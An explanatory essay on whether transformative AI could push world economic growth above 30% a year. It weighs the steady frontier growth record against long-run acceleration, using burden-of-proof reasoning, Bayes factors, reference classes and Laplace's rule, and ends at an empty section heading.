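# Historical growth modes and the burden of proof for AI-driven growth explosions

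## Two records of economic growth that point different ways

Economic growth is the increase in the value of the goods and services that people produce. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, and many projections for this century assume a similar or slightly lower rate. Some researchers think that artificial intelligence able to do most human work, including scientific research, could raise the rate to 30% a year or more. This would cut the time the world economy takes to double from about 23 years to less than three.

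Part of this disagreement is about AI, but much of it is about what the history of growth makes probable. The growth rate in the richest countries has hardly changed since the late nineteenth century, but the rate for the world as a whole has risen about a hundredfold since farming began. Forecasters make incompatible predictions for 2100 depending on which record they extend.

### Growth rates and doubling times

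Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It is the global counterpart of a country's gross domestic product (GDP). Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a summary written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), equivalently defines GWP as the number of people multiplied by their average income. The growth rates of population and average income roughly add up, so if population grows at 1% and average income at 2%, GWP grows at about 3%. For most of history, nearly all of the growth was in population. Output per person, which leaves population out, is the better guide to living standards.

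Dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time in years. This works well when growth is slow, but at 30% it gives 2.3 years, while the correct figure is 2.6.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Output of 100, ten years later | Where the rate occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 2,300 years | 100.3 | GWP, thousands of years ago |
| 0.3% | about 230 years | 103 | GWP, a few centuries ago |
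| 2% | 35 years | 122 | US output per person since 1870 |
| 3% | 23 years | 134 | GWP now |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 1,379 | Threshold for "explosive" growth |

World economic growth is still close to 3% a year. The International Monetary Fund's October forecast for 2026 was 3.1%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

Economists use "exponential" to mean growth at a constant percentage rate, which is narrower than the everyday sense, often just "faster and faster". The yearly additions get larger, because 3% of a big economy is more than 3% of a small one, but every doubling takes the same amount of time. In accelerating growth, also called super-exponential, the percentage rate itself rises as the economy gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

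Suppose an economy's first doubling takes 1,000 years. If its growth is exponential, ten doublings take 10,000 years. If its growth rate instead doubles whenever output doubles, the second doubling takes 500 years, the third takes 250, and the tenth ends about 1,998 years after the start. All later doublings would have to fit into the following two years. Such a curve reaches infinity at a definite date if extended without limit, which no real economy can do. On a graph that gives each doubling the same vertical space, exponential growth is a straight line and accelerating growth bends upward.

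### Output per person at the frontier since 1870

Economists call the richest and most technically advanced economies the frontier, and they usually use the United States to represent it. They treat the frontier separately because a poorer country can grow very fast for a while by adopting techniques from elsewhere, as Japan did before it caught up and slowed. A frontier economy cannot grow this way, so its growth better measures how quickly new techniques raise output.

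That growth has been remarkably steady. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones plots average US income per person against a line that rises by 2.0% a year. Income stays close to the line for about 150 years, except when it falls below it in the Great Depression and recovers around the Second World War. Growth of 2% for that long multiplies income almost twentyfold. Over the same period Americans acquired electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Jones observes that apparently none of these changed the long-run growth rate (quoted in Timothy Taylor, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, Conversable Economist, 2026).

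The exact rate depends slightly on the starting date. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, puts US growth per person at 1.7% a year since 1820. Growth shows no sign of speeding up from either starting date, and growth at the frontier seems, if anything, to have slowed in the last two decades.

### World output since the beginnings of farming

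In the long record, by contrast, growth sped up. Ten thousand years ago, by the usual estimates, GWP took about 3,000 years to double. Around 1700 a doubling still took hundreds of years. By 1900 it took 20 to 30 years, and the most recent doubling Roodman counts ran from 2000 to 2019.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) reports that economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If this pattern continued, another tenfold increase would bring growth to 30% a year within a few decades.

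Growth seems to have sped up between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, slowed for about a thousand years, perhaps because of the decline of the Roman Empire, and then picked up again. All figures from before about 1800 are rough reconstructions. People who take the long record seriously also disagree about its shape. Some see one continuous acceleration, while others, following the economist Robin Hanson, see a few separate growth modes with sudden changes between them. Holden Karnofsky, former co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, compares the two readings in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*.

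The two records are compatible as descriptions of the past. One tracks output per person in a single rich country, while the other tracks total world output, which also reflects population growth and poorer countries catching up. Catch-up kept GWP growth rising until about 1960, decades after frontier growth had levelled off. But this difference in measures explains only part of the contrast, because Davidson finds that growth in output per person also rose over longer spans in the United States, England and France. The length of the period matters more than the choice of measure, since growth looks constant from 1870 onward but rises when the data start several centuries earlier.

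### What the two extrapolations imply for 2100

Davidson calls forecasts that extend the recent record the "standard story". In its central version, frontier output per person keeps growing at about 2% a year until 2100, and GWP grows slightly faster because of population growth and catch-up. The label also covers forecasts in which growth slows considerably or rises to 4%. Roodman describes a version in which world growth settles at 2.5% or less, because fewer countries will have catching up to do and population growth will slow even under the United Nations' high projection. Growth of 2.5% a year from 2026 to 2100 would make the world economy about six times larger, and growth of 3% would make it about nine times larger.

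Sceptics of transformative AI rely on this record. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* opens by observing that trend growth of output per person at the frontier has never exceeded 3% a year. Expert forecasts are consistent with this record. In the most comprehensive survey that Davidson could find on growth to 2100, the experts' mean estimate for world output per person was 2.1% a year, and all of them thought it 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. These answers may largely reflect the recent record, so it is unclear how much evidence they add. The organisers had given the experts growth figures for 1900 to 2000 but nothing about earlier acceleration, and they never asked directly about explosive growth.

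Forecasts that extend the long record make up what Davidson calls the "explosive growth story", in which GWP growth reaches 30% a year by 2100 and probably well before. In the most careful version, Roodman fitted a model of accelerating growth with random shocks to estimates of GWP since 10,000 BCE. Davidson used this model to estimate the first year of growth above 30%, and found a median of 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. GWP in the model goes to infinity in a median year of 2047. Roodman does not take this literally, since it would violate the laws of physics, but suggests it might be read as a sign that output could still increase enormously, with AI as the most plausible cause.

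At 30% growth a year, output would multiply almost fourteenfold in a decade, more than it would by 2100 at the standard story's 3%.

Davidson would put some weight on both extrapolations if the two trends were the only evidence. The recent record deserves more weight for near-term forecasts because its data are newer and better, but the longer series becomes more relevant for forecasts many decades ahead. This leads to a third position, the "ignorance story", which holds that growth has increased a great deal in the past and nobody is sure why, so one should neither expect another increase by 2100 nor rule it out. That seems a sensible starting point, but it doesn't specify how low a probability counts as "not ruling it out", so forecasters who say 1% and 30% could both claim to hold it.

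### Explosive growth, transformative AI and three separate claims

Davidson defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. To illustrate the speed, Davidson imagines past changes happening ten times faster. Electrification in Britain and the United States, which lasted from about 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. Going from the first commercial mobile phone in 1983 to 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021 would have taken about four. The definition covers only total output, so some fields could speed up much more than others, and the result need not be good for people.

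Transformative AI usually means AI that could bring about a change at least as large as the industrial revolution, for instance by automating research and most other work. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes it as AI powerful enough to bring about a "new, qualitatively different future", and concentrates on systems that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, defined it by its economic effect, as AI that drives GWP growth to roughly 20–30% a year. Under her definition, the probability of about 80% that she gave to transformative AI by 2100 is a forecast of world growth, and not only of what AI will be able to do.

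It helps to distinguish three claims: that people will build transformative AI, that this will speed up economic growth, and that growth will exceed 30% a year. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the next.

Davidson estimates a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives early enough for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100 and, if it does, a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows. Multiplying the two gives at least a 10% chance of explosive growth this century. Davidson also sees at least a 25% chance that the world economy will instead be doubling only every 50 years or so by 2100, which is growth of about 1.4% a year.

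*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but US growth of only 2.5% a year. When asked to assume rapid progress, with AI better than people at many cognitive and physical tasks, experts forecast growth of around 4%. That would be a clear acceleration for a rich country, but it is far below 30%. The experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy.

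One source of such disagreement is the difference between a higher level of output and a higher growth rate. In an illustrative calculation by Jones, reported by Conversable Economist, AI that replaced all cognitive labour, and with it half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. Spread over twenty years, this would add a little under one percentage point to annual growth, which would then return to its earlier rate. For growth to stay higher, AI would have to keep raising the rate at which the economy improves, for example by producing new ideas faster. The abstract of Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* describes faster growth from automated intelligence as "distinctly possible", but says that "weak links", the tasks that machines still do badly and that hold up all the others, are likely to slow its arrival. In Jones's simulations, growth can explode, "but slowly".

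## What "burden of proof" means for a forecast

Many people respond to a forecast of 30% growth by saying that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes it. The phrase comes from the courts, but a forecaster needs it for a different purpose.

### Verdicts and probabilities

In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden of proof, so if it offers no case, the court acquits. Debating societies put the same burden on the side that proposes the motion. Courts need such a rule because they must reach one of two verdicts even when the evidence is poor. They also consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one, so they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A jury that considers guilt 80% likely should therefore still acquit.

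A forecaster who is asked how likely it is that GWP growth will pass 30% by 2100 has to give a probability, and can't just reply that the other side hasn't made its case. To do this, the forecaster needs a prior probability, which is the probability to give the claim before considering a particular body of evidence, and a way to work out how far that evidence should move it. In this probabilistic sense, the burden of proof is the strength of evidence needed to raise a claim from its prior to the probability someone asserts. Every forecast has such a burden, including a forecast that nothing will change.

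Consequences matter after the forecast, when people decide what to do. A government can sensibly prepare for a disaster it thinks is only 5% likely. People who confuse the two senses of "burden of proof" can easily dismiss a possibility because it is only 10% likely.

### How much evidence a prior demands

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is simplest when written in odds. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The rule is:

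odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A claim with a prior of 1% starts at odds of 1 to 99, so raising its probability to 50% takes a Bayes factor of 99. If the prior is 20%, a factor of 4 is enough.

| Prior | Bayes factor to reach 10% | Bayes factor to reach 50% |
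|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | about 11 million | about 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 111 | 999 |
| 1% | 11 | 99 |
| 8% | 1.3 | 11.5 |
| 20% | already higher | 4 |

MacAskill (2020) says in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that, under reasonable assumptions, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that statisticians regard 100 as decisive. (A footnote in the chapter mistakenly defines the Bayes factor as the odds after the evidence, but the figures fit the standard meaning.) Bayes factors of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so four such independent trials give a combined factor of about 81, not quite enough to raise a claim from 1% probability to even odds.

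In these terms, the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" means that a claim with a very low prior needs a very large Bayes factor. The evidence need not be dramatic. In MacAskill's example of a shuffled pack of cards, any particular order has a prior probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet looking at the cards laid out face up is enough to establish the order, because one would almost never see that exact sequence if the cards were in a different order. Record investment in AI, though dramatic, has a small Bayes factor because it would be likely before a growth explosion but also fairly likely in an ordinary investment bubble.

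### The reaction "that's too wild"

In a 2021 essay on the burden of proof, Karnofsky tries to explain a common reaction to AI forecasts, which he shared at first, that the claim is just too wild. He suggests that people who react this way usually have in mind a simple way of looking at it, perhaps too simple but still relevant, that makes the claim look very unlikely. If a founder says that a startup will be the next Google, the listener thinks of the many startups that never came close. If someone predicts that college will be obsolete in ten years, the listener thinks of the centuries in which it wasn't. Such comparisons provide a prior, and one can then ask what makes this startup or this decade different.

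We can judge a forecast of transformative AI against how many centuries could be as important as this one is supposed to be, how long people have been trying to build such AI, how the economy has grown, or how earlier AI forecasts turned out. For the last comparison, Karnofsky draws on an Open Philanthropy review of past forecasts. According to the review, hype was greatest between 1956 and 1973, though there was less of it than people now claim, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial programs. A single period of overconfidence about human-level AI, half a century ago, is a reason to discount today's forecasts somewhat, but not by a factor of a hundred.

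The other comparisons lead to very different priors. Two of them use no data on economic growth.

### How few centuries can be the most important

Karnofsky puts the chance that this is the most important century for humanity, in one sense or another, at 15–30%. The obvious objection is that any one century is unlikely to be the most important of so many. People have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on the definition of "human", which is 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is about as long as the past, the chance that any one century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

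MacAskill makes a similar argument by counting people. He considers the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, where influence means how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources now instead of investing them for later. He argues that before looking at specific evidence, we should treat ourselves as random draws from everyone who ever lives. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. The arguments that AI makes this time decisive are informal and concern events that haven't happened, so MacAskill doubts that they deserve much more weight than one good trial, which has a Bayes factor of 3.

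MacAskill also calls the claim "fishy". Someone who deals a whole pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, someone who concludes that the present is the hinge of history should suspect a mistake in the reasoning, because common biases would easily lead to that conclusion. Current events are more vivid than past or future ones, and people who want more done about a danger tend to overrate it.

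MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), an earlier version of the argument, quantifies this. Suppose that people in one of the past hundred centuries had evidence that seemed just as strong. Then such evidence turns up about 1% of the time even when the claim is false, and its Bayes factor can't exceed 100, however compelling it feels. A Bayes factor of 100 would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill's overall estimate at the time was between 0.1% and 1%.

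False alarms matter for growth forecasts too, because arguments for radical change are weak evidence if they are common in periods when no such change follows. But the false alarms must be about the claim being made. MacAskill's candidates include the Reformation, the world wars and the start of the industrial revolution. Someone in 1800 who predicted a lasting jump in economic growth would have been right, even if they were wrong to think that theirs was the most influential time ever.

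Karnofsky's main reply is that this century is far from a random draw. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and it seems reasonable to give a 10% chance that people will found a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next hundred centuries, or about 1 in 1,000 for each century. Karnofsky admits that this is still roughly a hundred times too low. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 15–30% takes a Bayes factor of about 180 to 430, which is demanding but far below 10 million. Some of that factor might come from other unusual features of the present, such as how recently people built the first programmable computers.

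MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual, and considers rapid growth the best argument against his view. Even 2% annual growth can't last for 10,000 years, because the economy would then have to produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. But this only suggests that the most influential time may fall within the next few thousand years, and is no reason to pick this century over later ones.

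Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, also objects that MacAskill's tiny priors assume a vast future population, although many people who call this time decisive do so because humanity might soon die out. A forecaster who is unsure how many people will live should calculate the prior for each possible number and then average the results. Dividing one by the average number of people gives a very different answer. Suppose civilisation has an even chance of lasting 10 centuries or a million. The average is about 500,000 centuries, which suggests a prior of 1 in 500,000 that this century is the decisive one. But there is a one-half probability that civilisation lasts only 10 centuries, in which case the chance is 1 in 10, so the correct prior is about 5%. With a 10% chance that the present generation is the last, Mogensen finds that the prior is at least 13 orders of magnitude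 higher than MacAskill's most extreme figure, one in a million trillion.

Whichever number is right, it is the wrong prior for explosive growth, because the growth rate can rise tenfold more than once, while only one century can be the most important. The growth rate has already risen tenfold twice in the long record. A forecaster can reject the claim about the most important century and still think explosive growth fairly likely.

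### A prior from the effort spent on AI so far

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, starts from the history of AI research. The report concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the usual date for the start of the field. Each year this person hears how much researchers have put into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks how likely this person should think it is that AGI will arrive by a given date.

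A first answer comes from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used in the eighteenth century to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Under this rule, after n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(n + 2). If each year of AI research up to 2020 counts as a failed try at AGI, there have been 64 failures, so the chance of AGI is 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036.

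Davidson rejects this result because the same formula, applied in 1956 with no failures yet, gives a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. He instead chooses a lower probability for the first year, 1/N. In the simplest version, the yearly chance after n failures is then 1/(N + n). If N is 300, the 64 failures reduce the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%.

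A few decades without AGI are only weak evidence that it is far away. In this model, someone who thinks AGI very unlikely by 2036 must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

The answer depends mostly on N, and Davidson looks to four groups of comparable cases for guidance.

| Cases compared with AGI | First-year probability they suggest |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) |
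| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 |
| Past technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 |

Davidson thinks the first group is the most relevant. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI least. Davidson acknowledges that all four arguments are weak, and uses them to reach a preferred range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300.

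Measuring effort in researchers' working years or computing power, instead of calendar years, raises the estimates. The number of researchers and the computing power they use have grown fast, so the next few decades may contain a large share of all the work ever done on AI. With central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% using calendar years, 8% using researchers' working years and 15% using computing power. Davidson combines these measures, gives an initial 10% weight to the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI, and arrives at 8% by 2036 (plausible range 1–18%) and 20% by 2100 (5–35%).

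These estimates are from 2021 and deliberately exclude evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. Davidson thought at the time that this made the near-term figures too high, since the best systems then were nowhere near AGI. What AI has achieved since then is evidence for updating the prior.

The numbers are still useful for measuring a burden of proof. In 2021 Karnofsky gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. The corresponding priors for AGI are 8%, 13% and 20%. If AGI and transformative AI are treated as the same thing, moving from these priors to his forecasts requires evidence with Bayes factors of about 1.3, 7 and 8. Even from the low-end prior of 5% by 2100, reaching two in three takes a factor of 38, which is a real burden but far below the millions in the argument about influential people.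 The prior for explosive growth caused by AGI must be lower than the prior for AGI itself.

### The outside view and the reference class problem

Both calculations take what the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the outside view. Someone planning to write a textbook can estimate how long each chapter will take, which is the inside view, or find out how long similar books took other people, which is the outside view. The outside view is often more accurate because it includes delays nobody plans for. It also gives a forecaster a starting point that doesn't depend on how persuasive the case for AI sounds.

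The difficulty is deciding which cases are similar, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the same event can be classified in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. He argues that versions of the problem affect all the main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief, although many philosophers consider it a problem only for those who define probability as a frequency. A forecaster therefore can't avoid the problem by calling the prior a personal judgment.

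The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed estimating an event's probability from the narrowest class for which good statistics exist. This doesn't help when an event belongs to two classes with different frequencies and nobody has data on cases that belong to both. Reichenbach's only advice there was to collect more data, which is impossible for a forecast of growth this century because machines have not done most of the research in any past economy.

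The third row of the table shows how much the prior can depend on whether one counts years or technological progress. Suppose two past technologies transformed work and society. Spreading them evenly over the 10,000 years since farming began gives about a 2% chance of another per century. Davidson instead assumes that the chance in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, and gets about 1 in 130 per year for modern times, or about 54% over a century at that rate.

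Weighting the count by progress seems more sensible, since inventions come from research and not from the passing of time. But there is no general rule for choosing between counts, and a single figure for the burden of proof doesn't show which one was used. A range of priors, with the reference class for each, is more informative.

### Whether the burden always falls on whoever predicts change

Some sceptics would avoid these difficulties by requiring whoever predicts change to prove it, and by assuming until then that things will go on as before. This is a reasonable way to divide the work in a debate. It is also a good guide to probability over short periods, because next year's economy usually looks much like this year's.

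The assumption that growth will continue as before fails over long periods. If a change has a 1% chance of happening each year, "no change" is an excellent forecast for any single year, yet the chance that the change happens between 2026 and 2100 is about 52%. It is also unclear whether "as before" refers to the recent growth record or the long-run one. Someone who puts the probability of explosive growth at 1 in 1,000 is also making a confident forecast, and needs a reason for choosing that number over 1 in 20.

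A more careful version of the rule requires expert agreement. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* describes a sceptic who will take the forecasts seriously once hundreds or thousands of specialists have examined them and reached a consensus like the one on climate change. Karnofsky agrees that the small and insular discussion is a reason to look hard for mistakes. But no established field studies the question, and the technology could arrive before one develops. And if everyone ignored ideas that lacked a consensus, even true ones could never gain acceptance.

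This is a good argument for investigating the forecasts and preparing for what they predict, but it doesn't make them more probable. The lack of an expert consensus doesn't make them much less probable either. So few experts have studied the question that we would expect no consensus whether the forecasts are right or wrong.

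## The argument from a long stretch of steady growth

The usual reason for giving explosive growth a very low prior is the recent growth record. Writing in Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes the conclusion he wants to resist, that anyone who predicts transformative AI this century faces a very high burden of proof. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Growth at the frontier has been steady for about 150 years.
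2. A pattern that has lasted that long usually continues.
3. Transformative AI would break it.
4. So a forecast of transformative AI this century starts from a very low probability.

Karnofsky calls this a reasonable perspective, and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts that put transformative AI before 2036.

The growth record is direct evidence about growth but only indirect evidence about AI. Cotra defines transformative AI by its effect on growth, so anyone sure that growth will stay near 3% must rule out transformative AI in that sense. But they could still expect machines to do most research without raising growth above its usual rate. Firms and laboratories have automated a great deal since 1900, including nearly all calculation once done by hand, and the growth rate didn't rise.

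### Why the steady record is impressive

The steady growth rate is informative because several things were pushing it upward. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years, and Davidson notes that frontier countries have also been spending a rising share of their income on research. Yet the rate of growth per person stayed flat. Growth also got one-off boosts as women entered the workforce, education improved, and employers opened well-paid professions to people they had previously kept out. Davidson cites an estimate by the economist Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues that better use of talent may explain a significant part of US growth over 60 years. Without these boosts, growth would probably have slowed.

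Growth in rich countries seems to have slowed over the past two decades, and slower population growth will make it harder to keep adding researchers. Some economists also argue that productivity grows by the same amount each year, which would mean that its percentage growth rate keeps falling. A sceptic can therefore say that the recent trend points away from explosive growth.

The steadiness is clearest in the United States, though. In England and in Western Europe as a whole, growth was noticeably higher in the second half of the twentieth century than in the first.

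Some economists build the steady trend into statistical forecasts. They filter out business cycles and treat growth in each period as the sum of two parts:

growth = constant long-run average + temporary deviation

Davidson describes two forecasts of this kind for growth to 2100. Both have a mean of about 2% and a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, which puts 30% growth more than 25 standard deviations away. If the forecasts follow a normal distribution, the chance of growth that high is less than 1 in 10^137, and no evidence about AI could overcome such a prior.

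That number comes almost entirely from the assumption that the long-run average growth rate is constant. Under that assumption, explosive growth can happen only if the true average is already enormous and deviations from it have happened to cancel it out for more than a century. Anyone who thinks there is even a 1% chance that the average can change should base their probability of explosive growth almost entirely on that possibility. Davidson suspects that a model that allows growth to accelerate, fitted only to data since 1900, would still give explosive growth a small probability, but a much larger one than these forecasts do.

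### How often old patterns continue

Laplace's rule, which the previous section applied to AI research, also gives a rough test of whether a 150-year-old pattern is likely to last. After n periods without an event, the chance of no event in the next m periods is:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

This follows if the event has the same unknown chance of happening in every period and every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Averaged over these values, the probability of n uneventful periods is 1/(n + 1), and the probability of n + m uneventful periods is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the rule.

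If the event is a lasting acceleration of growth, then with 150 years of steady growth behind us and 74 years left until 2100, the chance of no acceleration by then is 151/225, or 67%. So the pattern "usually continues" in the sense that it is more likely than not to last the century, but a 33% chance of acceleration is far from very low. Getting that chance down to 1% would require a record of about 7,300 years of steady growth.

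The 33% is probably too high because the rule starts from a 50% chance in the first year. Davidson rejected the rule for AGI for the same reason. The chance of an acceleration by 2100 falls to 14% if we start from a first-year chance of 1 in 300, as in Davidson's central case for AGI, and to 6% if we start from 1 in 1,000. The rule also leaves out everything we know about why economies grow, including any causes that AI might change.

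An acceleration need not be an explosion, either. A lasting rise from 2% to 3% would count as an acceleration, and so would the 4% growth that Davidson still includes in the standard story. If one acceleration in ten became explosive, the 33% would shrink to about 3%, or to 16% if half did. Davidson thinks the share is large. His tentative central estimates are about 30% for explosive growth by 2100 and only 8% for a smaller but lasting rise above 5%, although he says that on another day the 30% might be 15% or 60%. Those estimates reflect his view that AI is the most likely cause of any acceleration, and we can't tell from the steady record whether he is right.

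### Counting by years or by doublings

Laplace's rule gives almost the same answer whether we count in months or years. Counting doublings of output doesn't change the answer much, as long as growth was steady throughout. US output per person has doubled about four times in 150 years and would double about twice more by 2100, so the rule gives a 2 in 7 (29%) chance of acceleration. The unit starts to matter when we include the millennia of slow growth before 1870.

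Suppose growth has accelerated twice in the past 12,000 years, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. That is one acceleration every 6,000 years on average, and at that rate the chance of another by 2100 is about 1%.

We can instead count by doublings of GWP, using the weights in Davidson's forecasting model to estimate how many there have been. The model reduces the weight of older data by 10% for each halving of GWP going back in time. An observation from 3000 BCE gets 23% of the weight of one from 2000, which corresponds to 14 halvings, and one from 1820 gets 53%, which corresponds to six. GWP therefore doubled about eight times in the 4,800 years before 1820 and six times in the next 180. It doubled once more between 2000 and 2019. Before 3000 BCE, at the early pace of one doubling in about 3,000 years, there would have been roughly two. That makes about 17 doublings by 2019,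 with about three more to come by 2100 if growth stays at 3%.

Two accelerations in 17 doublings is a 12% chance per doubling, and over three doublings the chance of at least one is 31%.

| Accelerations counted | Chance by 2100, counting years | Chance by 2100, counting doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Agricultural and industrial revolutions | 1.2% | 31% |
| Industrial revolution only | 0.6% | 17% |

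The bottom row leaves out the agricultural revolution because the series starts with it. A record that begins with farming is certain to include an acceleration there, so counting it inflates the rate. The alternative is to keep it and add the long period of foraging that came before. If the record starts two million years ago, the count by years gives less than 0.01%. The count by doublings still gives 21% if we suppose that foragers' output doubled ten times over that period.

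Roodman explains in an article for Open Philanthropy that the early GWP figures depend mainly on population estimates, because most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes another series, by the economist Bradford DeLong, which combines population estimates with crude guesses at income per person. But even if GWP in 10,000 BCE was half or twice the estimate, the number of doublings changes by only one, and the 31% becomes 30% or 33%.

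Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) questions whether growth accelerated steadily before the industrial revolution. In the online discussion of the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that accelerations come somewhat at random, on a timescale set by the current growth rate, so each doubling of output has a significant chance of bringing one. As with the count of transformative technologies in the previous section, a chance per doubling seems more plausible than a fixed chance per year, but two past accelerations are too few to settle which is right.

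Counting by doublings also helps the sceptic. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that, on Christiano's view, a long steady period in ancient times is weak evidence against acceleration because output hardly grew, while one of the same length today is much stronger evidence. At 0.03% a year, output grows less than 4% in 120 years, about a twentieth of a doubling, whereas GWP has doubled about five times since 1900.

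Davidson makes a similar comparison with earlier periods in which growth failed to rise. GWP grew only 1.7-fold in the slow period from 200 BCE to 1000 CE, and not at all between 1200 and 1400, but it grew 5.4-fold between 1970 and 2020. The recent pause is the shortest in years and the longest in doublings. At the frontier it is longer still, with about 120 years of steady growth in which GDP rose 10- to 15-fold. Growth sped up again after the earlier pauses, but Davidson thinks this says little about the current one, which is long enough to suggest a systematic cause and not just bad luck. (A later section discusses what that cause might be.)

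If each doubling has a 12% chance of bringing an acceleration, five doublings in a row will pass without one slightly more than half the time. The steady growth since 1900 therefore favours the view that accelerations have stopped by a Bayes factor of only about 2. Davidson concludes that 120 years of steady growth, after centuries of rising growth rates, "suggests agnosticism" about the next 80.

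A forecaster who can't choose between the units should average the results, as Mogensen did with different possible populations. Even someone who puts 80% weight on counting by years and 20% on counting by doublings gets a 7% chance of an acceleration by 2100. The chance is higher without a deadline. Garfinkel, though sceptical of the accelerating reading, says two past jumps in the growth rate should make us think at least one more is over 50% likely at some point.

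### Growth outside the observed range

A sceptic may accept all this and still object that growth of 30% a year is too far from anything on record. No large economy has sustained growth near that rate. Even China, which could adopt advanced technology from abroad, peaked at about 8%, according to Davidson's figures.

Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have failed before. In the data he uses, GWP growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Someone in 5000 BCE who ruled out 0.3% growth because nobody had ever seen it would eventually have been wrong, as would someone in 1400 who ruled out 3%. (Davidson's main text places the later forecaster in 1750, but growth in this series had already passed 0.3% by then.) Neither could have imagined what was coming, so our own difficulty in imagining 30% growth is a weak argument against it.

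But this reply relies only on the two occasions when the sceptic's rule failed and doesn't account for how long those failures took. Growth took about 6,400 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and about 500 to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Suppose someone had predicted at the start of every century since 10,000 BCE that growth would not reach ten times its previous record within the next hundred years. Given these dates, the prediction would have been right every time. Davidson acknowledges that reaching 30% by 2100 would be the fastest tenfold rise in history.

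He answers that the rises have been getting quicker, so we shouldn't expect the next one to take centuries too. That is a fair warning, but two intervals are very little to extrapolate from, and the simplest extrapolation has already failed. The second rise took about one-thirteenth as long as the first. If the third had sped up by the same factor, growth would have reached 30% around 1940.

The reply works better as an argument about priors. Suppose a forecaster had believed from the beginning that each doubling of output had a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing a major acceleration. The chance of seeing exactly two in 17 doublings would then have been about 1 in 7,500. For a forecaster who believed in a 1 in 20 chance, it would have been about 1 in 6. The historical record is strong evidence against the lower figure. But two accelerations in 12,000 years also fit a chance of 1 in 6,000 per year,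 which implies only about a 1% chance of another by 2100. Davidson's examples show that growth can leave its observed range, but we can't use them to estimate how likely this is within a lifetime until we decide whether to count years or doublings.

### How long growth at today's rate can last

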